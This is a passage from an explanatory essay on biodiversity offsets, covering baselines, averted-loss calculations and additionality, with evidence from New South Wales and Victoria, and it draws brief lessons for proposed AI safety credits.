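# Baselines and additionality in biodiversity offsets, and what their failures imply for AI safety credits

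## How biodiversity offsets work, and what an AI safety credit would be

A biodiversity offset is a conservation gain meant to compensate fully for damage that a project causes elsewhere. For example, a company that clears woodland for a road might pay a farmer in the next district to fence off and look after a similar piece of woodland. The idea dates from the 1970s. The United States adopted it in response to the loss of wetlands and Germany in response to the loss of scenic landscapes, according to *Biodiversity offsets*, a chapter from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

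Offset laws have since spread widely. *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future*, by Maron, von Hase and colleagues, uses 2019 data to count at least 37 countries with laws that require or enable offsets for some kinds of damage, and more than 100 with some provision for them. The OECD, using a 2024 edition of the same inventory, counts at least 42 countries that require offsets in some contexts and 66 more with policies that enable or guide voluntary ones. These counts probably make offsetting look more common than it is. Most of the laws cover only certain sectors or habitats (Mongolia's applies only to mining and petroleum extraction), and 60% of the countries with a mandatory policy have no documented evidence of any offset. That could be because records are poor or because nobody carried the offsets out.

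### Avoid, minimise, restore, offset

An offset is supposed to be a last resort, the fourth step in a sequence that planners call the mitigation hierarchy. The developer should first avoid damage, for instance by building somewhere less ecologically valuable or by keeping machinery away during the breeding season. It should then minimise the damage it cannot avoid, and then restore what it has disturbed on the site. An offset covers the damage that remains.

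The order matters because no two places hold exactly the same living things, and some are irreplaceable. If a mine would destroy the only known site of a plant, no amount of work on other land can make up for the loss, and the developer should leave the site alone. In practice, the first step is often the weakest. The OECD points out that environmental assessments tend to come after the developer has already spent much time and money on one design, and that only about a quarter of countries with offset policies require offsets to come last.

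The goal of the whole sequence is no net loss, meaning that gains at offset sites should at least equal the losses at development sites. The gain should go to the same species or ecosystems that the project harmed, be at least as large as the harm, and last as long, which usually means permanently for a car park or a quarry. Some governments now require a net gain. England, for example, has required a 10% gain from most new developments since 2024. Regulators can measure loss from today's condition or from a predicted decline, so the same project can fail or succeed depending on the crediting baseline (the reference level that a scheme subtracts from the outcome).

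### Habitat units

Checking that a gain equals a loss requires a common measure, and biodiversity doesn't have an obvious one. Bull, Suttle and colleagues (2013), in *Biodiversity offsets in theory and practice*, argue that every measure is a proxy, because no single number captures everything from genes to ecosystems. Area alone is a particularly poor proxy, since a hectare of weedy scrub counts the same as a hectare of old forest. The usual fix is to count habitat units, which are calculated by multiplying area by a score for condition.

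The Australian state of Victoria has one of the better documented versions. Its Department of Energy, Environment and Climate Action (DEECA) gives each patch of native vegetation a condition score between 0 and 1, based on how close the patch is to the mature, natural state of that vegetation type before 1750. Under DEECA's *Guidelines for the removal, destruction or lopping of native vegetation* (2025), a patch's area in hectares multiplied by its score gives its "habitat hectares". Two hectares with a score of 0.5 equal one habitat hectare, the same as one hectare with a score of 1.

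Two further adjustments turn this into what a developer owes. The standard *Native Vegetation Removal Report*, a document that accompanies Victorian permit applications, gives the formula for ordinary cases:

general habitat units = area × condition × (0.5 + strategic biodiversity value ÷ 2) × 1.5

The strategic biodiversity value, also scored from 0 to 1, ranks the location against the rest of the state. If the two hectares above are somewhere with a value of 0.6, the bracket comes to 0.8 and the developer owes 1 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 units. Multipliers like the 1.5 are a common way to allow for the risk that gains don't arrive. The amounts can be tiny. In the *Native Vegetation Removal Report* (2024) for the Frasers Solar Farm, the proposed clearing covers 0.078 hectares and the required offset is 0.016 units, which implies vegetation in poor condition, with a score of roughly 0.14 to 0.27.

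A unit like this makes trading possible by leaving out some aspects of biodiversity. Bull and colleagues note, for example, that habitat hectares do not measure genetic diversity. DEECA addresses one omission by counting large old trees separately, because new plantings cannot replace them in any reasonable time.

### One trade, from permit to credit

Suppose a developer in Victoria wants to clear those two hectares. It applies for a planning permit from the regulator, normally the local council. The developer has to show that it can't avoid or further reduce the clearing without undermining the project. It also has to provide evidence that it can obtain a suitable offset. If the council approves the application, the permit requires the developer to secure the offset before clearing starts, as DEECA's *I need to secure an offset* explains.

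The seller is a landholder who has native vegetation and is willing to look after it. An accredited site assessor scores the vegetation, writes a management plan (fencing, weeds, pest animals) and estimates the gain the plan should produce. DEECA's offset team then checks the assessor's work. Together, the assessor and the department act as the certifier, a body other than the buyer and seller that attests that a credit meets the scheme's rules. The landholder signs a security agreement that also binds every later owner of the land. Some landholders do this through Trust for Nature, a conservation body that registers a covenant on the land and becomes a party to the credit trade.

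Once the agreement is in force, the credits go onto a state register and the landholder can sell them. DEECA's *Rules of the Native Vegetation Credit Register* (2023) allow this before the management has produced any improvement. A credit therefore represents, when sold, a binding promise to manage the land and a forecast of the improvement that will result.

The developer searches the register, or hires a broker to do it, and signs a trade agreement. Payment is usually due within 28 days, according to DEECA's leaflet for buyers (2024). The price must cover the continuing cost of managing the site and fall within 30% of the recent median. Once the developer has paid, the Registrar, who runs the register for DEECA, transfers the credits and allocates them to the developer's permit number. Nobody can then sell or use them again. The developer receives a certificate of the allocation, shows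 it to the council and can start clearing.

If the landholder later neglects the site, DEECA can freeze any credits still for sale and withhold outstanding payments. These measures penalise the landholder, but they don't restore the vegetation that the developer has already cleared, and a finalised trade cannot be reversed.

### Kinds of offset and ways to deliver them

The landholder's gain can come from two sources. A restoration offset improves damaged habitat or creates new habitat, for example by removing a drain so that a wetland can refill, or by replanting a hillside. An averted-loss offset claims a gain for preventing expected damage, usually by giving a site legal protection or by changing what people do there. For example, the Kipeto wind farm in Kenya, which threatened two species of vulture, worked with local communities to reduce accidental poisoning of the birds. According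 to the OECD, of the roughly 13,000 offset projects that researchers have identified worldwide, about 19% rely on restoration, 20% on averted loss and 46% on a mixture.

Gains from restoration are easier to check than gains from averted loss. A successful restoration produces a visible change, such as a wetland where there used to be a dry field, although the wetland might have come back by itself. A successful averted-loss offset leaves a forest looking the way it did before. Its gain consists entirely of avoided clearing, and the size of that gain depends on how likely the forest was to be cleared without the offset.

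A developer can deliver an offset in three ways. It can do the work itself, on its own land or through a contractor, and stay liable for the result. It can buy credits on a market, as in the trade above, and responsibility for the gain then generally passes to the seller. Or it can pay a fee into a fund, and a public agency or charity becomes responsible for finding and paying for the conservation work.

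Each route has its own problems. Developer-led offsets in the United States suffered from weak monitoring for decades. In 2008 federal regulators applied the same standards to all three routes and gave preference to banks, the businesses that create wetland credits for sale. The banks' share of the market rose from 30% in 2010 to 60% in 2017, while the developer-led share fell from 50% to 15%. When developers pay fees, the money can go unspent. Developers paid 9.6 million Australian dollars into Queensland's offset fund between 2014 and 2018, and by 2019 the state had spent or committed only 1.5 million of it.

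The word "credit" causes some confusion because voluntary markets use it too. A credit is a certified unit of claimed gain that someone can exchange for money, permission or reputation. Victoria's developer buys one to meet a legal duty created by particular damage. The buyer of a voluntary biodiversity credit is typically a company that wants to show it is doing something for nature, and it need not match the purchase to any damage. Some promoters of voluntary credits insist that they are not offsets. Maron and colleagues doubt that this distinction will last, since they expect most of the demand to come from companies that want to counterbalance harm, whatever they call it. If so, voluntary credits could displace offsets, which have stricter rules. The *Civil society statement on biodiversity offsets and credits*, a campaign document, rejects both because, it says, they let private markets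 set the price and the priorities of conservation.

### Why a shortfall becomes a real loss

Offsets often fall short, but so does a lot of other conservation. In one meta-analysis that Maron and colleagues cite, conservation measures improved on what would otherwise have happened in about two-thirds of cases, and it isn't clear that offsets do worse. Offsets differ from other conservation measures in the consequences of failure.

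Suppose a government grant pays a landholder to produce ten units of habitat and only four appear. The taxpayer has overpaid, but there are four more units of habitat. If the same ten units were an offset, a developer would already have destroyed ten units in exchange for them. The net result would be a loss of six units, which the permit would record as zero. Maron and colleagues describe such a shortfall as an actual loss that regulators might not have allowed if they had known the offset was inadequate.

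If the council would have approved the clearing anyway, the ten units would have been lost with or without the offset, and the four are a gain. The evidence on whether offsets lead to more damage is mixed. Studies in New South Wales and Florida found no association between the arrival of offset policies and the rate of ecological harm. Other research found that the option of an offset gives developers and planners more room to negotiate, which suggests that some projects are approved that would once have been refused. Offsets can also discourage damage by putting a price on it. When developers could use software to see what each layout of a project would cost them in offsets, their final plans did much less harm than their first drafts. So a failed offset doesn't always cause the damage it was supposed to cover, but it does mean that the developer has not kept the promise attached to the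 permit.

The OECD reports on a sample of 24 projects that aimed for no net loss. Nine achieved it on every outcome the researchers considered, eight on some and seven on none. Of the projects that promised more than one unit of gain for each unit of loss, 64% reached the goal, compared with 17% of the others. The sample is small, but it suggests that a generous margin for error helps.

### AI safety credits

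An AI safety credit would be a tax, regulatory or tradable benefit that an AI developer, customer or funder receives for claimed safety gains. The idea exists only as proposals, and no market in such credits is known to operate. If the benefit were a tax break, a credit for safety work that the company was going to do anyway would mostly waste public money. If the benefit were permission to do something risky, the credit would work like an offset, and a shortfall in the safety gains would leave the public with a risk that a regulator had allowed because it expected those gains to make up for it. In both cases, as with biodiversity offsets, the size of the gain depends on what would have happened without the credit. An outsider assessing a forest offset can at least look at what happened to similar forests nearby. But an AI company's plans for its own safety work are mostly internal, and there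 are only a handful of comparable companies, so outsiders may be unable to tell what it would have done without the credit.

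## Baselines: what a gain is measured against

The gain from an offset is the difference between two outcomes:

credited gain = outcome with the offset − assumed outcome without it

An assessor can eventually measure the first of these on site. The second is the crediting baseline, which schemes set in two main ways. A fixed baseline is a measured state at a known date, such as the condition of a wood on the day its owner signs up. A counterfactual baseline is what would have happened without the offset. Nobody can observe that, so a scheme that uses a counterfactual has to predict it.

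Suppose a wood holds 10 habitat units today and still holds 10 after 20 years of fencing and weeding. The owner has produced no gain against a fixed baseline of 10 units. But if the baseline is a predicted decline to 8 units without that work, the same wood gives the owner 2 units to sell.

Officials also choose a baseline for the land a developer wants to clear. If they assume that this land would have deteriorated anyway, the developer has to offset less. Assuming a steep decline can therefore help a developer twice, by reducing the offset required at the development site and by inflating the credits earned at the offset site. *Environmental offsets 5 setting the baseline* (2025), on the blog Pannell Discussions, warns that an assumed decline at the development site tends to come true, because the offset only has to replace what would have remained after that decline.

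### How one project can both pass and fail

Bull, Gordon and colleagues (2014), in *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions*, built a simple model to see how much the reference point matters. In the model, a region loses habitat to development at a steady rate for 100 years. Each loss triggers an offset that immediately creates the same amount of habitat, which then stays in constant condition. These assumptions are generous, since real offsets take years to mature and some never do. The researchers ran the model with the rest of the region getting worse, staying the same or getting better on its own, and measured the results against different reference points.

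| Background trend | Compared with the region at the start | Compared with no development and no offsets | Compared with development and no offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting worse | Net loss | Net gain | Net gain |
| Stable | No net loss | No net loss | Net gain |
| Getting better | Net gain | Net loss | Net gain |

If the region is getting worse, the offsets replace habitat that was deteriorating with habitat that isn't. The region then has more biodiversity than it would if left alone, but the land that nobody has yet developed or protected keeps declining, so for most of the century there is less biodiversity than at the start. If the region is recovering, biodiversity increases, but it would have increased faster if nobody had built anything.

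Any offset is better than none, so the right-hand column always shows a gain and isn't much of a test. Some policies have still come close to using it. Maron, Brownlie and colleagues (2018) give the example of South Australia in *The many meanings of no net loss in environmental policy*. Officials there compared gains with what would probably have happened if development had continued without the policy. By that standard, a government could claim a net gain if developers cleared 99 hectares of forest instead of the 100 they would have cleared without the policy.

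Bull and colleagues then modelled a more realistic case, the native grasslands west of Melbourne. They started from a satellite-derived map of grassland condition, developed land parcels one after another, and secured offsets under rules taken from Victorian law. This time the offsets improved gradually. Averaged over 25 runs, development with offsets produced a net loss compared with the grassland at the start. It did better than no development, but only after about 30 years. When the researchers counted only the developed or protected parcels and ignored the deteriorating grassland in between, the same policy showed a net gain over the starting state from about year 20. The result therefore depended on which land they counted as well as on the reference point.

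Delivery matters as well as the baseline, because a good baseline can't make up for an offset that nobody carries out. In the general model, offsets that delivered only part of what they promised changed the long-run result more than uncertainty about the background trend did. This is partly because the model assumes that developers or offset managers eventually take over all the land, leaving none for the background trend to affect.

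### Relative and absolute no net loss

The first two columns of results correspond to two meanings of "no net loss". Absolute no net loss means at least as much biodiversity as there was on a fixed date. Relative no net loss means at least as much as there would have been without the project and its offset. According to Maron and colleagues, most schemes have aimed for the relative version and have usually presumed that biodiversity would otherwise decline. A trade can then meet its goal and still leave less biodiversity than before.

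A relative goal may be reasonable, because it charges developers only for the damage they cause. If invasive weeds are ruining a district's grassland, it seems unfair to make one road builder pay for the weeds as well as for the road. But most people who hear "no net loss" probably take it to mean that the losses stop, as the 2018 paper by Maron and colleagues points out.

Governments often promise both without saying so. The 2018 paper compared policies around the world and found that national goals tended to refer to a fixed state, while the offset rules meant to help achieve them often assumed a decline. Australia's national framework, for example, aimed to increase the extent of native vegetation, but offset policies there assumed it would continue to be lost. If developers don't have to make up the difference, taxpayers do.

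### What an assumed rate of decline is worth

Maseyk, Maron and colleagues (2020), in *Improving averted loss estimates for better biodiversity outcomes from offset exchanges*, give the standard calculation for averted loss:

gain from protection = (chance of loss without the offset − chance of loss with it) × area

Protecting 100 hectares produces an immediate gain of 100 hectares only if someone was about to clear all of it. Otherwise the gain builds up slowly, as land that might have been cleared by then remains intact.

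Suppose a landholder protects 100 hectares of woodland for 20 years and loses none of it, and the scheme assumes that unprotected woodland disappears at 0.5% a year. At that rate, only about 90.5 hectares (100 × 0.995²⁰) would have remained without protection. The landholder earns credits for the other 9.5 hectares, and a developer can buy those credits and clear 9.5 hectares of similar woodland elsewhere.

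Now suppose the real rate of loss is 0.13% a year. Without protection, 97.4 hectares would have survived, so the offset saves only about 2.6. The developer has still cleared 9.5 hectares, so the result is a net loss of about 7 hectares of woodland.

With the trade, 100 hectares remain across the two sites. Without it, assuming for simplicity that the developer's patch would have survived intact, 90.5 + 9.5 = 100 hectares would have remained at the assumed rate, but about 107 at the real one. Even if the assumed rate is right, the total still falls from 109.5 hectares to 100, and the developer's patch is certain to be lost, while the loss avoided at the other site was only possible.

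Gibbons, in *Lessons from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting in New South Wales*, gives 0.50% as the annual loss assumed under the state's policy and 0.13% as the actual loss. A developer needs about 10 hectares of protected woodland for each hectare it clears at the assumed rate, but about 39 at the actual rate. A regulator approving a single trade could easily miss the difference between the two rates because it looks small.

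### How steep the assumed declines have been

New South Wales was not unusual. In *Locking in loss* (2015), Maron, Bull and colleagues compared the crediting baselines in offset policies across Australia with recent estimates of the rate of woody vegetation loss. Every jurisdiction allowed credits for averted loss, but few stated the decline they assumed, so the researchers worked it out from how each scheme calculated credits. The implied declines were as high as 4.2% a year and, on average, more than five times as steep as recent losses.

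A decline of 4.2% a year would remove half of an unprotected wood in about 16 years. Under that assumption, the 100 hectares in the example would earn about 58 hectares of credit instead of 2.6.

Some of the baselines covered the condition of vegetation as well as its extent, so comparing them with lost area alone could make a reasonable assumption look excessive. A wood can deteriorate badly without anyone felling it. But condition would have to be falling quickly to justify these baselines, and in the schemes where the researchers could separate the assumptions about condition and extent, the condition figures didn't reflect such a fall. Declining condition might therefore explain some of the gap, but it doesn't seem enough to explain a fivefold one.

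In *Outcomes from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting* (2018), Gibbons, Macintosh and colleagues estimated the effect of an inflated baseline on one policy. They added up a decade of approvals in New South Wales under a law that allowed broad-scale clearing only if it improved or maintained the environment. The state approved the clearing of 21,928 hectares of native vegetation and established 83,459 hectares of offsets, almost four hectares for each hectare cleared. But 82% of the offset area was existing vegetation whose gain consisted of averted loss, and the policy overestimated how quickly that gain would build up. The researchers estimated that the policy would take 146 years to achieve no net loss of area.

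Offsets that rely on averted loss take a long time to deliver their gains, as a rough calculation shows. About 68,400 hectares of the offsets relied on averted loss. If 0.5% of that land would otherwise be lost each year, protecting it would save around 340 hectares in the first year. At a loss rate of 0.13%, it would save around 90.

The 146-year figure also depends on developers having done what they promised. Gibbons notes that the state kept no record of whether they had met their conditions or whether the vegetation had improved as predicted. If some offsets were never carried out, the wait would be longer.

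The same study's results for habitat quality appeared better. The researchers predicted net gains in 10 of the 14 attributes they used to judge quality, and the overall score rose. However, the gains were in things that are easy to restore, such as tree seedlings, and in the score they made up for losses of things that aren't, such as the mature trees whose hollows some birds need for nesting.

*Evaluation of averted loss gains under Victorian biodiversity offset policy* (2024) compares the gains credited in five exchanges that Victoria permitted in 2019 and 2020 with the gains under plausible counterfactuals. The official figures probably overstated averted loss by between 3 and 240 times. If errors were this large across the whole scheme, up to 86% of the offsets that developers bought would fail to compensate for the damage.

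The 86% is based on only five exchanges, which may not be typical. The figure of 240 also needs care, because when the plausible loss is close to zero, even a modest claim is a huge multiple of it. Averted loss is also only one part of a Victorian credit, alongside improvement from management. Still, an earlier study by O'Brien, *Critical review of assumptions of gains in biodiversity under Victorian offsetting policy* (2020), points the same way. It looked at two exchanges and found that the assumed gains depended on the state of the vegetation, the land uses the owner had given up and the management the owner had promised. The assumptions were not fully explicit, and data on unprotected vegetation did not support the figures for averted loss. A satellite comparison, *Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation*, provides a more direct check on what Victorian offsets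 achieved.

The most recent evidence from New South Wales suggests that relying less on averted loss may not solve the problem. Gordon, Curtsdotter and colleagues (2025), in *Five years of offsetting native vegetation*, analysed 1,395 development and offset assessments from between 2017 and 2023. Offsets averaged 4.9 hectares for each hectare of development, and in some cases exceeded 20. The expected gains came mainly from managing threats to vegetation already in moderate condition. Active restoration made up less than 20% of the offset area and only 7% of the credits.

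Gordon and colleagues could not tell from the available data whether any particular trade had achieved no net loss, but they judged that the programme as a whole was unlikely to. This was mainly because the losses are immediate and permanent while the gains arrive over 20 years, so the gains are unlikely to catch up while development continues. Suppose a scheme allows the loss of 100 habitat units every year and replaces each year's loss evenly over the next 20. After its first 20 years, the scheme will stay about 1,000 units short until development slows, even if every forecast is correct. A regulator could avoid this by requiring offsets to mature before the damage occurs, but a more accurate crediting baseline would not help.

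### When averted loss is worth nothing

Averted loss should be counted as zero, even when the threat to a site is real, if whoever destroyed the site would have had to provide an offset for it.

Maron and colleagues (2018) explain this with an imaginary mining company whose new mine will destroy 500 plants of a threatened species. The law requires an offset for any new mining that harms the species, but not for livestock grazing. The company offers to protect another part of its lease, where 700 of the plants grow. It says there is an 80% chance that it would otherwise mine that land too, so protecting it saves 0.8 × 700 = 560 plants. Because this is more than the 500 it will destroy, the company claims a net gain.

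The real gain is zero, because if the company had mined the second site, it would have had to produce 700 plants somewhere else. Protecting the site prevents both the loss and the offset that would have made up for it. *A quantitative framework for evaluating the impact of biodiversity offset policies* (Peterson, Maron and colleagues, 2018) calls for the same correction across a whole policy. Anyone who counts the losses that protection avoids must also count the offsets it avoids.

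The company could instead buy the farm next door, where grazing is expected to reduce the number of plants from 600 to 400. If it removed the livestock, the population should rise to 650, a gain of 250 plants. All of them would count, because no law would have made the farmer replace the plants that the animals destroyed. That covers only half of the company's debt, so it would have to do more elsewhere. This option therefore appears inadequate while the other appears to produce a surplus, even though only this one does any good.

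So the more kinds of damage an offset law covers, the less averted loss there is to sell. Under a complete and perfectly enforced law, the only losses left to avert would come from threats such as weeds, disease and climate change. Gibbons similarly asks how calculations under New South Wales's no-net-loss policy can assume continuing losses from development.

Enforcement is never perfect, so some miners would avoid providing an offset, and protecting land from them would save some plants. If one mine in four escaped its obligation, protecting the 700 plants would save 0.8 × 700 × 0.25 = 140 of them on average, far fewer than 560. A government that let developers claim those 140 would be creating credits out of its own failure to enforce the law. Maron and colleagues acknowledge that offset policies work imperfectly, but they would still exclude losses from these mines, because counting them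 would weaken the policy further.

### Estimating losses from evidence

If schemes assume too much decline, one remedy is to use better estimates. Under the Australian government's national offset policy, for example, a calculator has asked for the risk that someone will destroy the proposed site, but has not prescribed a method for estimating it. Maseyk and colleagues found that the resulting requirements were inconsistent. Assessors may also overestimate the risk in good faith. People tend to confuse how bad a loss would be with how likely it is, so a site that contains something rare may seem more at risk than it is. Recent development nearby can have a similar effect because it's easy to remember.

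Their alternative is to start with what has happened to similar places. An assessor following their method would:

1. Measure how quickly similar habitat in the same region has disappeared in recent years.
2. Ask whether destroying the proposed site would itself require an offset. If so, the chance of loss is zero for the purposes of the calculation.
3. Otherwise, use the regional rate, unless there is good, published evidence that this particular site faces a greater threat.
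4. Repeat the estimate for the site with protection. The chance of loss may not fall to zero, because some kinds of legal protection still allow activities such as mining.
5. State the period that the estimate covers.

For Australian forests, the first step is fairly easy. Maseyk and colleagues describe work that used satellite images to measure forest loss in each local government area between 2005 and 2014. Multiplying the average annual rate by 20 gave the risk over the 20 years that the national policy considers. The highest average rate in any area was below 1% a year, so even there, protecting 100 hectares would earn less than 20 hectares of credit.

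Calculating baselines from images of recent losses would be a large improvement, because anyone with the images can repeat the calculation and an assessor who wants a higher figure has to explain why. Some companies already do something similar. Rio Tinto based the future scenarios for its mine in the Anosy region of Madagascar on recent losses in the region, although its offset strategy for the Oyu Tolgoi mine in Mongolia relied on expert judgement.

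The method has acknowledged limits. Past losses are a poor guide when the price of beef or timber jumps, or when a government changes its clearing laws. A district-wide average can hide the difference between a steep hillside that nobody wants and a flat field next to a growing suburb. Satellites are less reliable for grassland and other habitats without trees, and records of habitat condition are often missing. Past losses may also include clearing that would have required an offset, which makes the estimate too high. If protecting one wood moves the clearing to another, the region may gain nothing.

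Allowing exceptions for particular sites is also risky, because a landholder could create a threat to be paid for removing it. But if regulators allow no exceptions, they will underpay the owners of land that really is in danger. Probably the best they can do is demand strong evidence for exceptions and keep monitoring unprotected sites so they can correct the assumed rate later. This would improve future trades, but it wouldn't bring back habitat that developers had already cleared under the old rate.

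Better estimates would also make averted loss much less useful to developers. At New South Wales's actual rate of loss, they would have to protect 39 hectares for every hectare they cleared, which few would want to do. That may be one reason optimistic assumptions have lasted. Maseyk and colleagues suggest that people are willing to accept unrealistic assumptions about future loss because they want to keep offset requirements politically acceptable.

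### Fixed baselines and what they leave out

The other response is to measure gains against a fixed starting state instead of a prediction. In England, a developer whose site holds 10 habitat units before construction must end up with at least 11 across the development and any offset sites. The habitat must be maintained for 30 years, according to the Green Finance Institute's *Revenues for Nature* (2024). Australia's Northern Territory also requires an absolute net gain. An accounting tool for New Zealand's Department of Conservation uses a static baseline too, which its designers chose because future losses are hard to predict and exaggerating them has serious consequences.

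A fixed baseline removes the easiest way to produce credits without any real gain, which is to claim that a wood was about to disappear. A certifier can compare two measurements taken years apart without deciding what would have happened without the project. The measurements may still be wrong, but another assessor can check them.

The date matters, however. By 2000, most of the Aral Sea had turned from a salt lake into scrubland, so a baseline from that year would set a very different goal from a 1960 baseline. A government can also choose a fixed state that is worse than today's. South Africa sets its offset ratios so that enough of each vegetation type would survive to meet a national target if developers cleared some of what remains and protected the rest as offsets. This allows further losses but at least sets a limit on them.

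The main drawback of a fixed baseline is that it gives no credit for averted loss, even when the threat is real. If loggers are about to cut down an ancient forest and a developer pays to save it, the forest is in the same state as before, so the developer gets no units for it. The Kenyan wind farm that worked to reduce the poisoning of vultures would also get nothing unless the number of birds went up. Developers would have to spend money on planting and restoration, even where protecting existing habitat would do more good.

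This is a particular problem for habitats that people don't know how to recreate. Gibbons criticizes how New South Wales used averted loss, but notes that in theory it suits damage to biodiversity that is hard to restore. For an old forest, the only useful offset within a human lifetime may be to save another old forest. Under a fixed baseline, regulators would often do better to refuse permission for the damage, but that works only if they are willing to. Governments could also pay for urgent protection directly, without letting anyone use it to justify damage elsewhere.

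Australia's federal government has recently been moving away from averted-loss offsets. The Samuel Review, an official inquiry into federal environmental law, found that most offsets were of this kind. It also found that they gave weak protection to habitat that may never have been at genuine risk, according to *EPBC Act Reforms*, a summary of the review's findings by the law firm MinterEllison. In a submission on the government's 2026 draft offsets standard, the environmental group Conservation Council ACT Region (2026) described the draft as a significant shift away from protecting relatively intact habitat under threat.

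But the draft did not specify what a gain would be measured against. The Australian Academy of Science (2026) complained that it never clearly defined "net gain", and that the accompanying policy paper's definition, which referred to "an agreed baseline", had no legal force. The Biodiversity Council pointed out that the term could mean an absolute or a relative gain.

The final version, the Australian Government's *National Environmental Standard (Environmental Offsets) 2026*, dates from August. *New National Environmental Standards for Offsets, Community Engagement and Data* (Shea, Rafie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard measures the improvement from an offset against a baseline for the offset site, and the net gain that the developer must achieve against a baseline for the damaged site. The developer can add up improvements from several offsets to reach the required gain.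 Two explicit baselines should make it easier to see which assumption is responsible for a credit.

Fixed baselines have another weakness when nature is recovering by itself. Suppose a farmer stops ploughing a poor field because it no longer pays. Over the next 20 years the field turns into scrub and then young woodland, and its score rises from 2 units to 6. A fixed baseline gives the farmer 4 units to sell. Bull and colleagues point out that a land manager in a region with increasing biodiversity could spend nothing on conservation and still meet a goal of no net loss. Both of the certifier's measurements would be correct, but the woodland would have grown without the credit.

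## Additionality: whether the gain would have happened anyway

A gain is additional if it would not have occurred without the credit. The woodland on the abandoned field is not additional. A bad baseline can lead a scheme to credit gains like this, but a scheme with a good baseline can credit them too. Officials usually set a baseline for a whole region or habitat type, while the credits go to individual landholders, who may not be typical.

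Suppose a district has 100 farms, each with 10 hectares of woodland. Over the next 20 years, 10 of the farmers will clear all their woodland and the other 90 will leave theirs alone. Officials correctly predict that the district will lose 10% of its woodland, so they give 1 hectare of credit to each farmer who agrees not to clear. If 20 farmers join at random, about two of them will have planned to clear, so the scheme will issue 20 hectares of credit and save about 20 hectares of woodland. But if all 20 come from the 90 who were never going to clear, the scheme will issue the same credits and save no woodland.

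### Self-selection

The farmers who join probably won't be a random sample, because the agreement costs some of them much more than others. Suppose it pays 5,000 dollars, and a farmer who cleared the woodland could earn 40,000 dollars from crops. A farmer who wants to plant crops will refuse, while one who likes the woodland, or whose land is too steep to plough, is paid for changing nothing. This tendency for those who would have acted anyway to enrol first is called self-selection. AI developers that already do a lot of safety work would likewise be well placed to claim a credit for it.

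Buyers have little reason to reject credits for gains that would have happened anyway. The law professors Salzman and Weisbach point out in *The Additionality Double Standard* (2024) that a seller who isn't changing anything can afford to charge less, and that a polluter may be happy to buy the cheaper credit. They compare this to Gresham's law, the idea that bad money drives out good.

Self-selection is also easy to miss. In the example, the district still loses 10% of its woodland, so the baseline looks right. The enrolled farms lose none of their woodland while the other 80 farms lose 12.5% of theirs, so anyone who only compares the two groups will think the scheme is working.

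Researchers who interviewed Australian landholders found that many join conservation schemes for reasons other than money, such as an attachment to nature or a sense of duty to the land. This is a problem for offsets because the owner most likely to look after a wood properly for decades is also the most likely to have kept it without a credit.

### What happened to Victoria's first offsets

*Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation* (2023) provides probably the best evidence on self-selection in a biodiversity scheme. Zu Ermgassen, Devenish and colleagues used satellite data from 2008 to 2018 to follow offsets in Victoria, Australia, that landholders had enrolled between 2006 and 2008. Trees and shrubs already covered more than 95% of some sites, totalling 2,702 hectares, so their owners could add little and the gain in woodland area had to come from averted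 loss. The other 501 hectares had gaps where woodland could regenerate.

The researchers estimated the counterfactual in two ways. They first searched 364,290 other land parcels for ones that resembled the offsets in features such as rainfall, slope, soil, land use and distance from roads. This matching deals with differences in the land, but the researchers had no data on the owners. They then compared the offsets with parcels whose owners enrolled between 2017 and 2019, and so were not offsets for almost all of the study. Those owners had also volunteered, so they probably had similar attitudes, but their land was less similar. The early offsets were larger, had more trees to begin with and were in different districts.

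| Extra woodland on the offsets after ten years | Compared with matched parcels | Compared with parcels enrolled later |
|---|---|---|
| Averted loss (2,702 ha) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Regeneration (501 ha) | 138 ha (range 95 to 180) | 74 ha (range 19 to 97) |
| Regeneration, without one burned property | 120 ha (range 78 to 163) | About 30 ha (range −8 to 70) |

The burned property contained 12 of the early offsets, and the Black Saturday bushfires of 2009 destroyed all of its woodland. Trees can return quickly after a fire whether or not anyone manages the land, so including this property in the comparison with later enrolments could make the offsets look better than they were. When the researchers excluded it, they could no longer distinguish the gain from zero.

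The averted-loss result is the more damaging one because it covers most of the land. Woodland cover rose by 0.2 percentage points on these offsets and fell by 1.3 points on the matched parcels, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the difference was real, it would amount to only about 40 hectares saved in ten years. On the parcels that enrolled later, cover rose by 0.1 points before enrolment. Landowners who volunteer for the scheme seem to keep their trees whether or not they are enrolled.

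The estimate for regeneration falls by almost half when the comparison group is other volunteers. Self-selection would explain this, but differences in the land might too. Some of the later volunteers may also have let vegetation grow because they were thinking of enrolling and knew that intact vegetation earns more credits, which would make the early offsets look less effective than they were. The ranges for the two estimates also overlap slightly. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues favour self-selection because it fits the interviews, but they do not claim to have proved it.

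Woodland increased on the offset sites, but a long drought ended in 2010 and vegetation recovered across the state. A simple before-and-after comparison would not have separated the effect of the offsets from this wider recovery.

Across all their comparisons, the researchers estimated between 0 and 180 hectares of extra woodland over the decade. A government document reports that landholders cleared 245 hectares of native vegetation under the policy in roughly one year, 2006–07. Some of that was grassland, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and satellites can't show whether the offsets had fewer weeds or more small plants under the trees. But such improvements tend to be small, and the researchers thought the policy was unlikely to have achieved its goal of a net gain. Their findings also suggest that the 146-year estimate for New South Wales may be optimistic, because it uses the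 region's average clearing rate and doesn't account for who enrolled.

Victoria's scoring rules added to the problem. Landholders could earn units for legally protecting, maintaining and improving vegetation, but also for "prior management", which meant looking after it before joining the scheme. Officials awarded these last units to encourage people to take part, although the units represented no ecological gain. A developer could then use them to justify clearing vegetation now, based on work that someone had finished years ago. Rewarding past care may still seem fair, especially when a neighbour who let their land deteriorate has more improvement left to sell.

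Replanted land earned no units for prior management and fewer for maintenance and improvement. Keeping existing vegetation therefore earned the most units, although the evaluation found no effect there. Officials favored existing vegetation because new plantings often fail and take a long time to become good habitat, but they didn't account for planting being much more likely to be additional.

### Why some offsets do better

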